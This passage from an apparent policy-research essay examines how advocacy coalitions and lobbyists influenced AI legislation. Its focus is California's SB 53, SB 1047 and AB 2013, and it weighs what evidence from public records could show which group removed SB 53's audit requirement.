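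*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) offers a reason to expect such influence. AI changes quickly, companies know far more about it than officials do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Legislators who realise how little they know ask for help, and much of the expertise belongs to the companies they want to regulate. Researchers such as Bengio and the employees who signed letters may have helped the coalition most by giving legislators technical advice that did not come from a company's lobbyist.

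*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out, but that many other interests would try to sway a central AI regulator. These include educators, the healthcare industry, lawyers and media companies, whose incomes AI threatens. By this argument, members of the pro-regulation coalition could themselves capture a regulator and use safety rules to protect their jobs. The frontier laws passed so far provide little evidence of this, since they do not restrict the use of AI to replace workers. But they also create few regulators worth capturing, so the argument has not been tested much.

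Two other studies use public records. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) looks at how evidence reaches regulators through public comments, and *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses themes in the Senate's AI oversight hearings of 2023 and 2024. Comments and testimony show what people asked for in public, but to show influence, a researcher has to connect a request with a later change in the text of a law.

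*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) traces opponents' objections to AB 2013, California's law on training data, through successive legislative analyses and the amendments that followed. Legislators reduced the required disclosure from "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary", allowed companies to give general ranges instead of exact numbers, and exempted some systems, such as those that operate aircraft. Opponents also wanted the law to cover only high-risk AI, but legislators instead limited it to generative AI. The final law has no enforcement provisions of its own.

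This is better evidence than a list of supporters because it matches particular objections with particular amendments. But it still relies on the order of events, and the bill's author might have narrowed the definition of AI anyway after noticing that it covered ordinary software. The opponents got only part of what they wanted on risk, which makes their influence more believable, because an author who was just tidying up the text would have had no reason to move partway towards their position.

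### What evidence would show that a coalition mattered?

A coalition could get a bill onto the agenda, protect particular clauses or block a bill it opposes. Success at one of these is weak evidence that it can do the others.

The best evidence that a group put a bill on the agenda would be a draft that predates the legislator's interest, or the legislator's statement that he would not have introduced the bill without the group. Evidence against it would be that he was already working on the idea, or that similar bills appeared in states the group had never approached. By this standard, the evidence that a group put SB 1047 on the agenda is fairly good. Unions, parents' groups and actors play no part in either published account of how Senator Wiener took up AI risk, so it seems that a narrow group started the bill and the broader coalition joined later.

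Showing that a coalition protected a clause requires evidence that opponents seriously attacked it and that the bill's author kept it because supporters would otherwise have left. If the clause survived after its supporters stopped defending it, something else must have saved it. CalCompute, the public computing cluster that Economic Security California Action wanted, stayed in both California bills, but even an opponent of SB 1047 had praised it. Because the clause faced little opposition, its survival is weak evidence of the sponsor's power.

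Blocking a proposal is the easiest success for a coalition to claim and perhaps the easiest to exaggerate, because most proposals fail anyway. In the first two years of the study by Baumgartner and colleagues, policy stayed the same on 68 of the 98 issues, so a coalition that opposed changes at random would have had an impressive record. Convincing evidence would be legislators who had agreed to a ban and changed their minds after hearing from the coalition. Senator Blackburn's withdrawal from her deal with Senator Cruz comes close. Her office's calls and emails from the last weekend of June 2025 could show whether children's advocates or musicians persuaded her, whether she had already decided to withdraw, or whether Republican leaders asked her to because they needed to pass the budget.

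### Who removed the audits from SB 53?

SB 53 lost its audit requirement between July and September 2025, and at least four explanations are plausible. Trade associations may have demanded the deletion, or an AI company may have asked for it privately. Newsom's office may have made it a condition of his signature. Wiener and the sponsors may have volunteered to drop the requirement to save the rest of the bill.

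In its September analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributed the deletion to opponents' concerns, which supports the first two explanations, but it did not name the opponents. The analysis also reproduces much of a letter that CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet wrote after the final amendments. The associations thanked Wiener for requiring less detail in safety plans, but the reproduced passages do not mention audits. They also called a $1 million fine excessive for a paperwork error, although Wiener had just cut the maximum by 90 per cent. The associations might have sounded more satisfied if they had negotiated these concessions, so somebody else may have been bargaining too. However, they may have left out audits simply because lobbyists have little reason to discuss a clause that has already been deleted.

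Anthropic's letter in the same analysis praises the bill's main requirements and does not mention audits either. Anthropic supported compulsory audits in Illinois the following year, so the omission does not show that it had opposed them.

| Record | What it could show | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|
| Successive versions of the bill | When the audits disappeared | Yes |
| Committee analyses | How staff explained the deletion | Yes, but they name nobody |
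| Opponents' letters from 16 July to early September | Who objected to the audits while they were still in the bill | The September analysis quotes only a later letter |
| Lobbying disclosures | Who paid to lobby on SB 53, and how much | Yes, but they list bills, not clauses |
| Amendments proposed by the governor's office | Whether Newsom wanted the audits removed | No, state law exempts the governor's correspondence |
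| Messages between Wiener's office, the sponsors and the companies | Who suggested the deletion and what they got in return | Only if one of them releases the messages |

A letter from TechNet demanding the deletion of the audits would be useful evidence, but it would not settle whether TechNet caused the deletion if Newsom's staff had made the same demand that week. We would also need to know whether Wiener would have kept the audits if TechNet had said nothing. Drafts from his office might help, for instance by showing that he rejected the associations' request in August and gave way only after a meeting with the governor's staff.

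The sponsors' own messages would be the best evidence about the coalition, because the text of SB 53 doesn't show why Wiener dropped the audits. If Encode threatened to abandon the bill and Wiener dropped them anyway, Encode had little power over a bill it sponsored. If Encode instead suggested dropping them in exchange for Newsom's signature, it used what power it had to get a law it could accept.
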